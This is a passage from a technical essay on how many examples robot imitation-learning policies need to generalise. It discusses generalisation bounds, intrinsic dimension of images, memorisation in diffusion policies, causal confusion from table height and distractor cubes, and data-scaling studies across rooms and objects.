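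This figure is loose because the bound treats all 2^160,000,000 settings alike, whereas training is much more likely to produce some than others. A refined version gives each policy a weight before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the policy that training finds. If policies with short descriptions get large weights and the trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, the requirement falls back to about 690,000 examples, even though the network has ten million parameters. The bound is also only a sufficient condition, and a network can generalise from far fewer examples than any known bound requires.

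Batterman and Woodward argue that classical learning theory gives uninformative bounds for large networks because it assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, so its guarantees have to hold even for data that are hard to learn from. They think the structure of real images mainly explains successful generalisation. They accept that a network's tendency to learn certain functions can sometimes be redescribed as a smaller H, but the experiment with random labels supports their emphasis on data, since the network and its tendencies were the same with real and random labels and only the data differed.

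### A bound for robot policies that use images

The weighted approach has produced useful guarantees for robots. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) trained a robot arm to lift mugs using a 128-by-128-pixel depth image from an overhead camera. Even if each pixel could take only 256 depth values, there would be more than 10^39,000 possible images.

They collected 300 demonstrated grasps in a simulator, which took about an hour, and trained a network on them by behaviour cloning. Besides the image, the network receives ten random numbers that select one of the possible ways to grasp the mug. Because these numbers are random, the network gives a distribution over policies, P₀. They then froze the network and adjusted only the distribution of the ten numbers by trying out grasps in 500 new simulated environments, each with its own mug and starting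 position. This gave a new distribution over policies, P.

Their bound on the expected failure rate in new environments is

failure rate in training + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

N is the number of training environments, and KL(P‖P₀) measures how far the second stage moved the distribution. This term plays the same role as ln|H| in the simpler formula. Because the second stage adjusts only the distribution of ten numbers, the KL term can stay small even though the network has many parameters.

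With 500 environments, a slightly tighter form of the bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 93.0% in new environments, with probability 0.99. The measured rate in 500 simulated test environments was 98.4%, compared with 83.3% before the second stage. On a real arm with 25 mugs, the policy succeeded 25, 25 and 24 times in three rounds of tests.

The guarantee was weaker for harder tasks. For a mobile robot that had to steer around a table and a chair using colour and depth images, 1,000 environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 74.1% and a measured one of 79.9%. These tasks are narrow, and the second stage needs a simulator that can score attempts. But the results refute the claim that a finite dataset can never guarantee anything about unseen images.

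Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, applies a related bound to larger policies that use a pretrained image encoder. The bound limits the gap between a policy's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution. For a fixed encoder, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many examples halve it. The bound is also tighter when the encoder keeps less information about the observation beyond what the action reveals. For example, an encoder that keeps the cup's position but discards the lamp's brightness gives a tighter bound than one that keeps both. But a policy with a small gap can still perform poorly, because its error on the training data may be large, and discarding information can increase that error.

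### Few independent ways to vary

Suppose a camera photographs a cup that can stand anywhere on a table, and nothing else changes. Each image has 150,528 values, but two numbers, the cup's position along and across the table, determine all of them. The images lie on a curved two-dimensional surface within the 150,528-dimensional input space. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways they vary, is two.

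Petersen and Zech prove that if all inputs lie on a smooth surface of this kind, its dimension replaces the number of pixels in the exponent for network size. The same substitution works in the grid argument for the number of examples, so at ε = 0.01 the cup needs about 100² = 10,000 examples instead of 10^301,056. The surface still has to be smooth enough, and the right action has to vary smoothly along it.

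Nobody knows the true list of variables for photographs, but researchers can estimate how many there are. On a two-dimensional surface, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbouring points, and on a ten-dimensional one about 1,000 times as many. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Phillip Pope and colleagues applied this principle to distances between neighbouring images. They estimated about 7 to 13 dimensions for the MNIST digits and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they included.

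These numbers are much smaller than the pixel counts, but they don't solve the problem on their own. A grid with ten values in each of 13 dimensions has 10^13 cells. MNIST's 60,000 training images are enough for only about 2.3 values per dimension, and ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million are enough for fewer than 1.4 values in each of 43 dimensions. Networks classify both collections well, so they must be doing more than filling in gaps between closely spaced examples.

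Robots may face more dimensions. Paxton counts 78 for a scene with ten objects, excluding lighting and the objects' shapes. Many of these dimensions may be irrelevant to the task, since the position of a plate across the kitchen rarely affects how to grasp a cup.

The estimates are low partly because pixels are highly redundant. Batterman and Woodward describe a study by Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. Pixels on the same object tended to have similar brightness, with sharp changes at the edges of objects, and the statistics of contrast stayed the same when they averaged pixels over ever larger blocks. Images of noise have no such pattern. Batterman and Woodward add that few photographs fall near the boundary between categories such as cats and dogs, which makes classification easier still. This second advantage may not carry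 over to grasping, where a difference of half a centimetre can make a grasp fail.

### Functions made of small parts

A function of many inputs can be much easier to learn if it consists of simple functions that each have few inputs. *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with eight inputs, built from seven functions that each take two. Four functions each combine two of the original inputs, two more combine those four results in pairs, and the last combines the remaining two results.

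They compare a shallow network, which has a single hidden layer, with a deep network whose layers follow this arrangement. For n inputs and accuracy ε, the shallow network needs on the order of (1/ε)^(n/s) units if the function is known only to have s continuous derivatives. The deep network needs on the order of (n − 1)(1/ε)^(2/s). With eight inputs, ε = 0.1 and s = 1, the shallow network needs 100 million units and the deep one needs 700, ignoring constant factors.

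These results are given in units, but the finite-class bound can convert them into numbers of examples. The deep network has four parameters per unit and the shallow one has ten. At 16 bits per parameter, the deep network takes 44,800 bits to describe and the shallow one 16 billion. If an answer within 0.1 counts as correct, then for a 1% error rate and δ = 0.01 the bound requires about 3 million examples for the deep network and 1.1 × 10^12 for the shallow one. This comparison is rough and assumes that training finds parameters that fit.

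According to Poggio and colleagues, the advantage comes from the small number of inputs to each part. Convolutional networks have this property because they process an image in small patches and then combine the results. They also reuse the same parameters for every patch, but this is not the main source of the exponential advantage.

This is harder to turn into a number for a whole camera image. Petersen and Zech prove a similar theorem for any arrangement of parts, but the constant in their proof grows exponentially with the number of parts. An image with 150,528 inputs would need at least 75,264 two-input parts to use every input once, so the theorem gives no practical estimate. It does show that the exponent depends on the size of the parts rather than the size of the image.

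Whether good robot actions have this form depends on the task. It seems plausible for grasping a cup, because edges make up an outline, the outline determines the cup's position and width, and these determine where the gripper should go. Chapman's block-stacking program had the same kind of structure and based each decision only on what it found at a few markers.

### Symmetries

A symmetry is a change to the input that leaves the right output the same or alters it in a known way. If a cup moves ten centimetres to the right, the grasp should usually do the same. A learner with this rule built in could extend one demonstration to the whole table, instead of needing about 3,000. With two objects, if the action depends only on their relative position, the learner has about 12,000 relative positions to cover instead of the 9 million combinations.

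Symmetries in real robot tasks are only approximate. A cup looks different from another angle, and an arm may be unable to reach the far corner of the table with the same grip. Symmetry therefore reduces the number of examples most when the system first converts the image into positions in space, but we still have to ask how many examples it needs to do that.

### The argument from physics

Lin and colleagues give a general reason to expect such structure. They argue that the images that interest us come from physical processes with simple laws, so a neural network can often use on the order of 256 × 1,000,000 parameters instead of a list of 256^1,000,000 probabilities.

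In the laws of physics, the equations for a system's energy usually multiply at most four variables together. Things directly affect only what is next to them, and the laws are often the same at every place and time. These features reduce the number of parameters to learn. For example, if a formula for the probability of n air-pressure readings from a microphone involves at most pairs of readings, it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 parameters. That is 501,501 for 1,000 readings. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2,000 parameters remain, and if the rule is also the same at every moment, there are three.

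Lin and colleagues also argue that images arise in a series of simple steps. In their simplified example, a choice between cat and dog leads to a choice of colour, shape and posture. These determine a two-dimensional picture, which is then scaled and shifted before a background is added. They prove that one can infer the original choice by undoing the steps one at a time, without losing any information about that choice that the image still contains. A deep network could devote some of its layers to undoing each step.

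But simple physical laws can't be sufficient for learnability. A computer running a cryptographic hash function obeys the same laws of physics as a cat, yet no known learner can recover the pattern in its output. Lin and colleagues themselves mention cryptography as a deliberate attempt to defeat pattern-finding. They also concede that if one observes only some of the variables, or observes them through an arbitrary function, the result "will generally be a mess". A camera hides many variables because it records a flat projection in which objects block one another.

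Their account also concerns the size of the network, not the number of examples. Batterman and Woodward avoid part of this difficulty by starting with statistics measured in image datasets and asking whether networks use them. In the MNIST digits, for instance, patterns among three pixels separated the numerals clearly better than patterns among two. This evidence doesn't depend on a claim about physical processes in general, but it is about particular images, so researchers would have to repeat the work for the images and actions of robots.

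### Outside the convex hull

People often say that networks interpolate on new images, meaning that they fill in values between known examples. One precise definition uses the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle they form. By this definition, a learner interpolates if the new point lies inside the hull and extrapolates if it lies outside.

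*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun, 2021) argued that for datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training points. To see why, suppose every point consists of d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A new point can be inside the hull only if some training point reaches at least as far in the new point's direction. With many dimensions this is very unlikely, because a typical point is far from the centre but has only a small component in any one direction. For N training points, the probability that a new point is inside the hull is at most N/2^(d/2 + 1). With 100 dimensions and 3.6 × 10^8 training points, it is below one in six million.

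This result implies that policies have to extrapolate nearly all the time, but a point outside the hull can still be very close to the data. If 360 training points are spaced evenly around a circle with a radius of one metre, their hull is a polygon with 360 sides. Any new point on the circle is outside that polygon but within nine millimetres of a training point. The result therefore supports the counting argument less than it seems to.

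The same is true of images of a moving cup. The average of a picture with the cup on the left and a picture with the cup on the right shows two faint cups, not one cup in the middle. So a real picture of the cup in the middle is not an average of the other two, even though the cup's position is halfway between theirs and the right gripper position may be too. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that their result casts doubt on using this definition of interpolation to judge how well a model generalises. The hull is a poor measure of coverage, so we can't tell whether a policy will fail on an image from the fact that the image is outside the hull.

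### What the guarantees assume

The finite-class bound and the bound for the mug-lifting robot both assume that training and test situations are drawn independently from the same distribution. They therefore limit only the average error over that distribution, with each situation weighted by its probability.

Suppose a policy is guaranteed to fail at most 1% of the time, and glass cups appear in 1% of the training situations. The policy could fail with every glass cup and still satisfy the guarantee. In a kitchen where half of the cups are glass, it could fail half of the time. This would not violate the guarantee, which applies only to the mix of situations seen in training. Wang notes that robots in use typically meet a far broader range of situations than their datasets contain.

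Ren and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when they moved a box-pushing policy from simulation to a real robot. The bound from 1,000 simulated environments guaranteed 88.8% success on the easier version of the task. In three rounds with 15 blocks each, the real robot succeeded 12, 13 and 14 times, or 86.7% overall. They suspected that imperfect depth images and small differences in how the real arm moved caused the shortfall. With only 45 attempts, it could also be chance. Either way, the guarantee covered only the simulator.

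Independence also matters for counting examples. Neighbouring frames in a recording are nearly identical. If the cup stays in one place during each of five recordings, the dataset contains only five independent cup positions, however many frames it has. Meeting the requirement of 690,000 examples would therefore take far more recording than the 19 hours or so needed to capture 690,000 frames at ten frames a second. Once the robot acts for itself, its errors affect what it observes next, so the assumption can fail even in the room where people recorded the demonstrations.

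## Do trained policies generalise, or retrieve the nearest training image?

Robot policies do both. A policy trained on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup replayed one of them almost exactly, whatever its cameras showed, while other policies have adjusted their actions to situations missing from their data. Small changes can determine whether a policy generalises. In one experiment, lowering a table by eight centimetres reduced a vision-language-action model's successes from 30 in 30 attempts to none, and removing one of the model's inputs restored all 30.

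### A lookup table that grasps cups

Like π0, a diffusion policy produces actions by removing noise from random numbers. Such policies typically have over 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers also train them well past the point where the error on held-out data starts to rise, which would usually make a network perform worse on new inputs. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they work anyway because the network memorises the demonstrated action sequences and recalls the one that belongs to the most similar training image.

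To test the idea, they built the Action Lookup Table, a policy that does this explicitly. Its encoder, a neural network, turns each observation (images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, plus the gripper's position and orientation) into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The image part of the encoder starts from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. Training then adjusts the encoder so that two altered copies of the same observation have embeddings that are close together, while different observations have embeddings that are far apart. This training does not use the recorded actions. Afterwards, the table stores the embedding of every training frame, along with the demonstration it came from and its place in that demonstration.

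When the robot acts, the policy works as follows.

1. It encodes the current observation.
2. It compares the result with every stored embedding and picks the most similar one.
3. If even that one is less similar than a set threshold, it treats the scene as unfamiliar and the robot carries out a safe fallback.
4. Otherwise, it replays the recorded actions from the matching frame onwards.

The policy repeats these steps as new images arrive, so it can respond when someone moves the cup during a run, as the project page for *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* shows.

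The 30 demonstrations each had the cup in a different position, evenly spaced over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. He and colleagues report that on a real arm under familiar conditions, the lookup table and a diffusion policy trained on the same recordings both succeeded every time. This version of the table used only the images, not the gripper's pose. It took about 0.009 seconds to choose its actions and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes.

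The lookup table has almost no exact matches for new images. It works because an action recorded for one image is also good enough for images near it. This contradicts premise 4 of the counting argument, at least for images this close to the data. The distance measure also matters, since a table that compared raw pixels instead of embeddings completed only 63.3% of the grasps.

But these success rates are for familiar conditions, which He and colleagues describe as cups placed exactly where they were in training. They report no success rate for cups between those positions, where the nearest recorded motion may not fit. So nearest-neighbour retrieval can be enough when the encoded training images are sufficiently close to what the robot sees, but the experiment doesn't show how close that is in centimetres. The table also grows with the dataset. A table for π0's demonstrations would need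 about 3.6 × 10^8 entries, and He and colleagues think their method probably won't scale well to large datasets.

### Does the diffusion policy retrieve too?

Two policies can succeed equally often and still work differently, so He and colleagues also examined the diffusion policy's own actions. They compared each path it produced with all the demonstrated ones, using the score

S = 1 − d₁/d₁₂,

where d₁ is the average distance from the new path to the closest demonstrated path, and d₁₂ is the distance between the closest and second-closest demonstrated paths. An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. If those demonstrations run four centimetres apart and the new path stays within two millimetres of one of them, the score is 0.95.

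The researchers put the cup between its training positions, moved it slowly through the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. Each time, the policy almost exactly reproduced a demonstrated path. When the cup stood between four training positions, the robot followed the demonstration for one of them instead of blending all four demonstrations. Even when they replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced one of its training sequences. It tended to produce the same one or two sequences across the unfamiliar images.

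The score measures only whether the policy repeats a demonstration, not whether the motion is useful. Seven test scenes kept the cup at a training position but had other changes, such as extra objects, different shadows and the animal pictures. The diffusion policy chose the right demonstration in five of these scenes. The lookup table also chose correctly in five, and it flagged the other two as unfamiliar.

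In two simulated tasks with 196 training demonstrations each, the match was close but less exact, with average scores of 0.88 for moving a can and 0.82 for placing a square ring on a peg. Another experiment suggests that the policy needs to memorise to work on so little data. He et al. held out a third of the demonstrations and checked the policy when its error on the held-out demonstrations was lowest. At that point, it could not yet reproduce even the actions it had trained on.

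Some policies trained on this little data behave differently. A later version of the paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares three policies trained on the same demonstrations. The diffusion policy memorised, while Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a smaller policy that predicts a chunk of actions without step-by-step denoising, interpolated between demonstrations but coped poorly with unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a vision-language-action model with extensive earlier training, interpolated and also coped with unfamiliar scenes. In their 2026 conference slides, He and colleagues describe GR00T's behaviour in those scenes as a mix of interpolation and memorisation, so the difference is one of degree. Since all three policies learned from the same demonstrations, a policy's response to an unseen image depends partly on its inductive bias and on what it learned before the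 demonstrations.

The amount of data also matters, although He and colleagues showed this only in a toy problem. They trained networks to generate points on the outline of a star. A large network trained on a small sample reproduced the sample points, while the same network trained on 100,000 points traced the whole outline. When trained on small samples of other shapes, the network sometimes filled the gaps where the points were dense. He and colleagues think that diffusion policies may similarly begin to generalise over actions as their datasets grow. In 2025 they considered such generalisation beyond the state of the art, but they had tested only small datasets, so we can't infer from their results how a policy trained on thousands of hours of data works.

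These policies may also succeed for a simpler reason. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2026) found that a small policy that computes its action in two steps and is trained by ordinary regression essentially matched flow policies on common behaviour-cloning benchmarks. Flow policies, which include π0, generate actions from noise. The paper concludes that modelling a distribution of actions matters less than people commonly believe. This result is compatible with retrieval but isn't evidence for it.

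### Earlier nearest-neighbour imitation

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (Pari et al., 2021) describes a nearest-neighbour method for retrieving robot actions from stored images. It uses a separately trained image encoder to find the training frames closest to the current one, then averages their recorded actions, giving closer frames more weight. The average can be an action that nobody demonstrated, which helps when a cup stands between two recorded positions. It can also be a bad compromise when the demonstrations show different ways of doing the task. The Action Lookup Table avoids such compromises by replaying a single demonstration, so it cannot adjust the motion for a position between recorded ones.

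Later methods combined stored actions with a trained network. One, proposed by Kaustubh Sridhar and colleagues in 2023, lets the network adjust a stored action within a fixed limit. Chengyang He and colleagues removed the network that computes actions, so their lookup table is a cleaner test of how well a policy can perform using only stored actions.

### Changing one thing at a time

Benchmark scores often don't show whether a policy generalises, because the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, has this weakness. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of π0 fine-tuned on LIBERO. The version given the robot's state (such as its joint angles and gripper position) scored 93.8%, and the version given only images and the command scored 94.5%. On a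 real robot, the same two designs performed very differently once the table height changed.

*LIBERO-Plus*, by Senyu Fei and colleagues, is one of two harder versions of LIBERO published in 2025. It separately varies the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the layout of objects, the lighting, the background, the wording of the command and the amount of image noise. Modest changes to factors such as the camera viewpoint and starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the command did comparatively little harm, but further tests indicated that the models tended to ignore the command completely, so this result doesn't show that they understood it. If a scene in the training data always appears with the same task, a policy can identify the task from the scene alone.

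*LIBERO-PRO*, by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, varied the objects, their starting positions, the commands and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the original benchmark scored as low as 0% under these changes. Some still carried out the learned grasp after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object. This resembles the diffusion policy's response to the picture of a cat, although these models were trained on far more data.

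Both benchmarks test near coverage, since they measure how far a scene can move from the training data before the policy fails. They provide little information about probability-weighted coverage. A factory can bolt its camera in place, so a policy that fails when the camera moves may still succeed in nearly all the situations it meets there. In homes, cameras and tables will differ from the recorded ones much more often.

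### The height of a table

Zhao and colleagues found why one such change was so damaging. They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder, using 300 demonstrations at a table 80 centimetres high. Then they changed the table's height and, in separate tests, the information the policy received about the robot's state.

| What the policy receives | 80 cm (as in training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
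| Images and robot state | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| The same, with the state shifted by hand to match the table | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| The same, with random noise added to the state's height value in training | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| Images only, ordinary wrist camera | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Images only, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

In the second row, shifting the state readings made the robot appear to be at its training height. The policy then succeeded every time, although the images still came from a table of a different height. The images therefore contained enough information for the task, but the policy had learned to rely on the gripper's absolute height, which had always been reliable when the table stood at 80 centimetres.

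Recording demonstrations at more table heights helped little. With 30 demonstrations at each whole centimetre from 75 to 84, a version of the policy that received the robot's state succeeded in seven of 60 attempts (11.7%) at 72 and 90 centimetres. Even if all seven successes came at 72 centimetres, the policy failed at least 23 of 30 times on a table just three centimetres lower than the lowest in its data. Training on nearby heights wasn't enough, because the policy could still associate its actions with the gripper's absolute height.

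Policies without state input also generalised better when trained on much more data. Zhao and colleagues recorded 10,000 demonstrations for the harder tasks of folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. When they shifted the robot's arms or the refrigerator sideways, the policies with state input succeeded in 18.3% and 11.7% of attempts, compared with 83.4% and 78.4% for those without it.

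### Causal confusion

The state readings are an example of a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the right action in training without being the reason for it. When a policy trained by imitation relies on such a cue, researchers call it causal confusion. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrated the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road. This policy predicts the recorded actions well, because the light is usually on while the driver brakes, but it may never start to brake by itself.

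In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an ACT policy on a simulated two-armed robot that had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. The red cube's position varied across training scenes, but every scene also contained six other cubes whose colours and positions never changed. The policy completed the handover in 89% of runs with those six cubes present, and in 23% with them removed.

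Most failures came after the robot reached the cube. It still touched the cube in 87% of runs but lifted it in only 54%. Removing six small cubes leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the new images were probably close to the training images in pixel values. The policy still often failed because it had learned to depend on the cubes that were removed.

Their remedy, Causal-ACT, searches for the parts of the encoded image that the task needs. The encoder turns each image into 153,600 numbers. At each training step, the method sets a random half of them to zero and gives the policy a record of which ones, so the policy learns to act on many different selections of the numbers. The researchers then run the trained policy with different selections, score each run by how much of the task the robot completes, and use the scores to estimate which numbers help. The policy keeps the best selection.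 It completed 82% of handovers without the six cubes and 96% with them. A random selection completed 48% without the cubes, so the search accounts for much of the gain.

Causal-ACT needs no new demonstrations, but it needs trial runs that someone or something can score. Chen and colleagues also tried more varied demonstrations. When each training scene still had six extra cubes, but in varying colours and positions, success on the empty table rose only from 23% to 34%. When the number of extra cubes also varied evenly between one and six, it rose to 91%. Every training scene had at least one extra cube, so the policy had learned to handle a case absent from its data. The variation that helped broke the link between the cubes and the action. Any number of additional recordings with the same six cubes in the same places would have left that link intact.

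### Changes that policies handled

The policies without state input handled even larger changes when Zhao and colleagues removed the overhead camera. Using only the two wide-angle wrist cameras, π0 put the pen in the holder in every attempt at a table height of 100 centimetres, after training only at 80. When they moved the holder 20 centimetres from its training position, it succeeded in 80% of attempts. With the overhead camera connected, it failed every attempt in both tests.

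This works because the policy outputs movements relative to the gripper's current position. When the gripper is ten centimetres above the table, the wrist cameras record nearly the same image whether the table is 80 or 100 centimetres high, and the same relative movement is right in both cases. The overhead image does change with the table's height. The design builds in a symmetry of the task, so demonstrations at one height also apply to others. Policies that output absolute positions or changes in joint angles failed in every test with a new height or a moved holder, even without state input.

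The result also blurs the distinction between generalising and retrieving. A diffusion policy without state input succeeded in 86.7% of attempts at the new table heights and 53.3% with the holder moved by five or ten centimetres. We would expect this even if diffusion policies mostly replay demonstrations, because a replayed relative movement ends in the right place on a higher table. The table height is new, but the situation has high near coverage in the wrist-camera images. A policy can therefore generalise in the usual sense, acting correctly on observations that were not in its training data, by retrieving the right stored movement.

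Zhao and colleagues note that image-only policies can be sensitive to the background and may need more fine-tuning when the robot and table are moved elsewhere. Wrist cameras make a higher table look familiar, but they don't do the same for a different room.

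## How much data have policies needed for new objects and new rooms?

A policy trained on about 1,600 demonstrations of a single short task, recorded in 32 rooms, succeeded roughly nine times out of ten in new rooms with new objects. Nobody has measured how much data a robot would need for most household tasks in most homes, and roboticists disagree about how to collect it.

### Pouring water in 32 rooms

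*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what kind of variety in demonstrations helps. People recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a handheld gripper, which carries a camera and logs how the hand moves, so they could work in any room without bringing a robot. The researchers trained diffusion policies on different parts of the data and ran them more than 15,000 times in the real world.

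In one task, the robot grasps a bottle, pours water into a mug and sets the bottle down on a red coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forwards on a mouse pad. Testers awarded up to three points for each step, and a policy's score is the share of possible points it earned.

When all the demonstrations came from one room, the score on new objects in that room passed 0.8 with eight training objects and 0.9 with 32. New rooms were harder, and with only a few training rooms, each additional room raised the score less than an additional object had.

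Two of the pouring datasets had 16 combinations of room and bottle, with 120 demonstrations per combination. One covered four rooms with four bottles each, and the other covered 16 rooms with one bottle each. In new rooms with new bottles, the policy trained in four rooms scored 0.52, and the policy trained in 16 rooms scored 0.74. The scores for the mouse task were 0.55 and 0.70. Adding three more bottles to each of the 16 rooms quadrupled the data, but the pouring score stayed almost the same, at 0.73.

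Repeated demonstrations in the same room also soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 rooms, each with its own object, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per room. Like neighbouring frames in a recording, demonstrations from the same room are not independent samples of the situations a robot will meet.

Lin, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms, with one object per room. They tried this on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. They tested each task 40 times across eight new rooms, with two new objects in each room. The robot succeeded 34 times at pouring, 37 with the mouse, 35 with the towel and 36 with the charger.

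### What the fitted curves predict

Lin, Hu and colleagues found that the gap between a policy's score and the maximum score of 1 falls roughly as a power of the number of objects, rooms or room-and-object pairs in the training data.

| What varies in training | Gap Y for pouring | Gap Y for the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one room | 0.825 × X^−0.703 | 0.826 × X^−0.697 |
| Rooms, with one object | 1.180 × X^−0.844 | 0.827 × X^−0.466 |
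| Rooms and objects together | 1.068 × X^−0.579 | 1.263 × X^−0.683 |

Based on the last row, doubling the number of pairs cuts the gap by about 33% for pouring and 38% for the mouse, so halving the gap takes about three times as many pairs. A learner that assumes only smoothness would need 2^150,528 times as many examples to halve its error on camera images. The measured gaps shrink about as fast as that learner's error would if it had fewer than two inputs. The comparison is loose because the scores don't measure worst-case error, but the number of possible images clearly doesn't determine how fast the gap shrinks.

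Lin, Hu and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per pair. By the same method, pouring would take about 3,200 pairs. They haven't tested this prediction, which extends a curve fitted to six points far beyond its largest value of 32 pairs. They also left out any term for errors that more data can't remove, because six points are too few to estimate one. If such errors exist, the score may never reach 0.99.

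The study does not test much of what people want from a household robot. Each policy does one task of two or three steps and takes no instructions, and the new objects belong to the same category as the training objects. The researchers expect generalising to new tasks to require data from thousands of tasks. They also expect that more dexterous tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per pair. A success rate of 90% is far below what most paid work requires. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds consistent gains from more varied data but no exponents that hold across tasks.

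### 46 settings instead of 100,000

Thirty-two rooms contain a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of lighting, table height, table surface and objects. They may still be enough if a policy can combine what it learned separately about each factor.

Suppose a robot has to put a fork into a container, and five factors can vary: the type of fork, its position, the container, the height of the table and the table's surface. If each factor has ten possible values, there are 10^5 = 100,000 combinations. Starting from one combination and changing a single factor at a time includes every value at least once in only 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 combinations, because each factor has nine other values. A sixth factor with ten values would multiply the 100,000 by ten but add only nine to the 46.

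The 46 settings are enough only if the policy can act correctly when several factors differ from the basic setting at once. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in simulation in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. They varied five factors with ten values each: object position, object texture, table texture, camera position and the presence of other objects. When only two factors varied, policies trained on data that included each value separately performed nearly as well as policies trained on all 100 combinations.

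Success rates were lower when all five factors varied. The best way to collect data was to change one factor at a time and keep the earlier changes, which covered a wider range of combinations. Adding demonstrations only in the basic setting didn't help much.

Gao and colleagues tested the fork task on a real arm with four values per factor, which gives 1,024 combinations. They recorded ten demonstrations in each of 16 settings, changing one factor at a time, and trained a policy on these and BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot recordings. They then tested it on pairs of changes that had appeared only separately in the 16 settings. The policy succeeded in 59 of 90 such cases. It succeeded in 28 when trained without BridgeData V2, and in 22 when trained with BridgeData V2 but with demonstrations from only the basic setting.

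The policy was worst at combining a new fork position with a new table height, succeeding in two of nine cases. Both changes affect how the arm must move to grasp the fork, so together they require a grasp that none of the new demonstrations contains. The policy also had trouble with a tall, narrow cup, which needs a different placing motion from the other containers.

Gao and colleagues conclude that policies combine factors best when at least one of them is visual, meaning that it changes the image but not the motion. The totals support this if fork type counts as visual along with table surface, since the four forks needed nearly the same grasp. On that count, the policy succeeded in 47 of 63 cases with a visual factor and 12 of 27 without one. If table surface is the only visual factor, the totals don't show the effect, because the policy succeeded in 23 of 36 cases for pairs that include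 table surface and 36 of 54 for the others.

Combining factors also helped in two kitchens that did not appear in the new demonstrations. The policy trained on the drifting settings and BridgeData V2 succeeded in 31 of 40 runs there, compared with 24 for the policy trained on demonstrations that changed one factor at a time. A policy whose new demonstrations all came from the basic setting succeeded once.

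### New categories of object and new homes

Objects of different classes, such as a bottle and a banana skin, usually differ more than two objects of the same class. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained policies on up to 16 classes of object and tested them on 16 new objects in a new environment. A separate network draws a box around the object named in the command in the camera image, and the policy learns to handle whatever is in the box. The policy trained on 16 classes, with about 50 demonstrations of each, scored about 85%.

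The detector therefore does part of the generalising. In cluttered scenes with similar-looking objects, policies guided by boxes scored 88% to 95%, while a comparable policy guided by text scored 40% to 63%.

Each additional class helped less than the one before. Wu and colleagues found that curves that level off fitted their results better than the power law of Lin, Hu and colleagues. But they had results for only five class counts, from one to 16, and all four curves they tried fitted fairly well. The choice of curve matters more for predictions, because a power law lets the gap shrink towards zero, while one of the other curves levels off above zero however many classes are added.

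Another 2026 study, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, found that new objects were harder than new scenes. It started with a trained policy and improved it by trial and error. Practising with more objects made the policy better on both new objects and new scenes. Practising with one object in up to 16 scenes hardly improved its performance on new objects. The paper's explanation is that a new object may need a new way of grasping, while a new scene mostly changes how things look. Lin, Hu and colleagues probably found new objects easier than new rooms because one grasp works for most bottles.

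Adding training objects can also help much less. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), a policy for a prosthetic hand succeeded with 26.8% of new objects after training on ten objects and 42.2% after training on 100. This tenfold increase removed only about a fifth of the failures, whereas by the curves fitted for bottles and mice it would have closed about four-fifths of the gap to a perfect score.

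For household robots, the most direct evidence comes from tests in homes absent from the training data. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on data from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the version trained on 104 performed nearly as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

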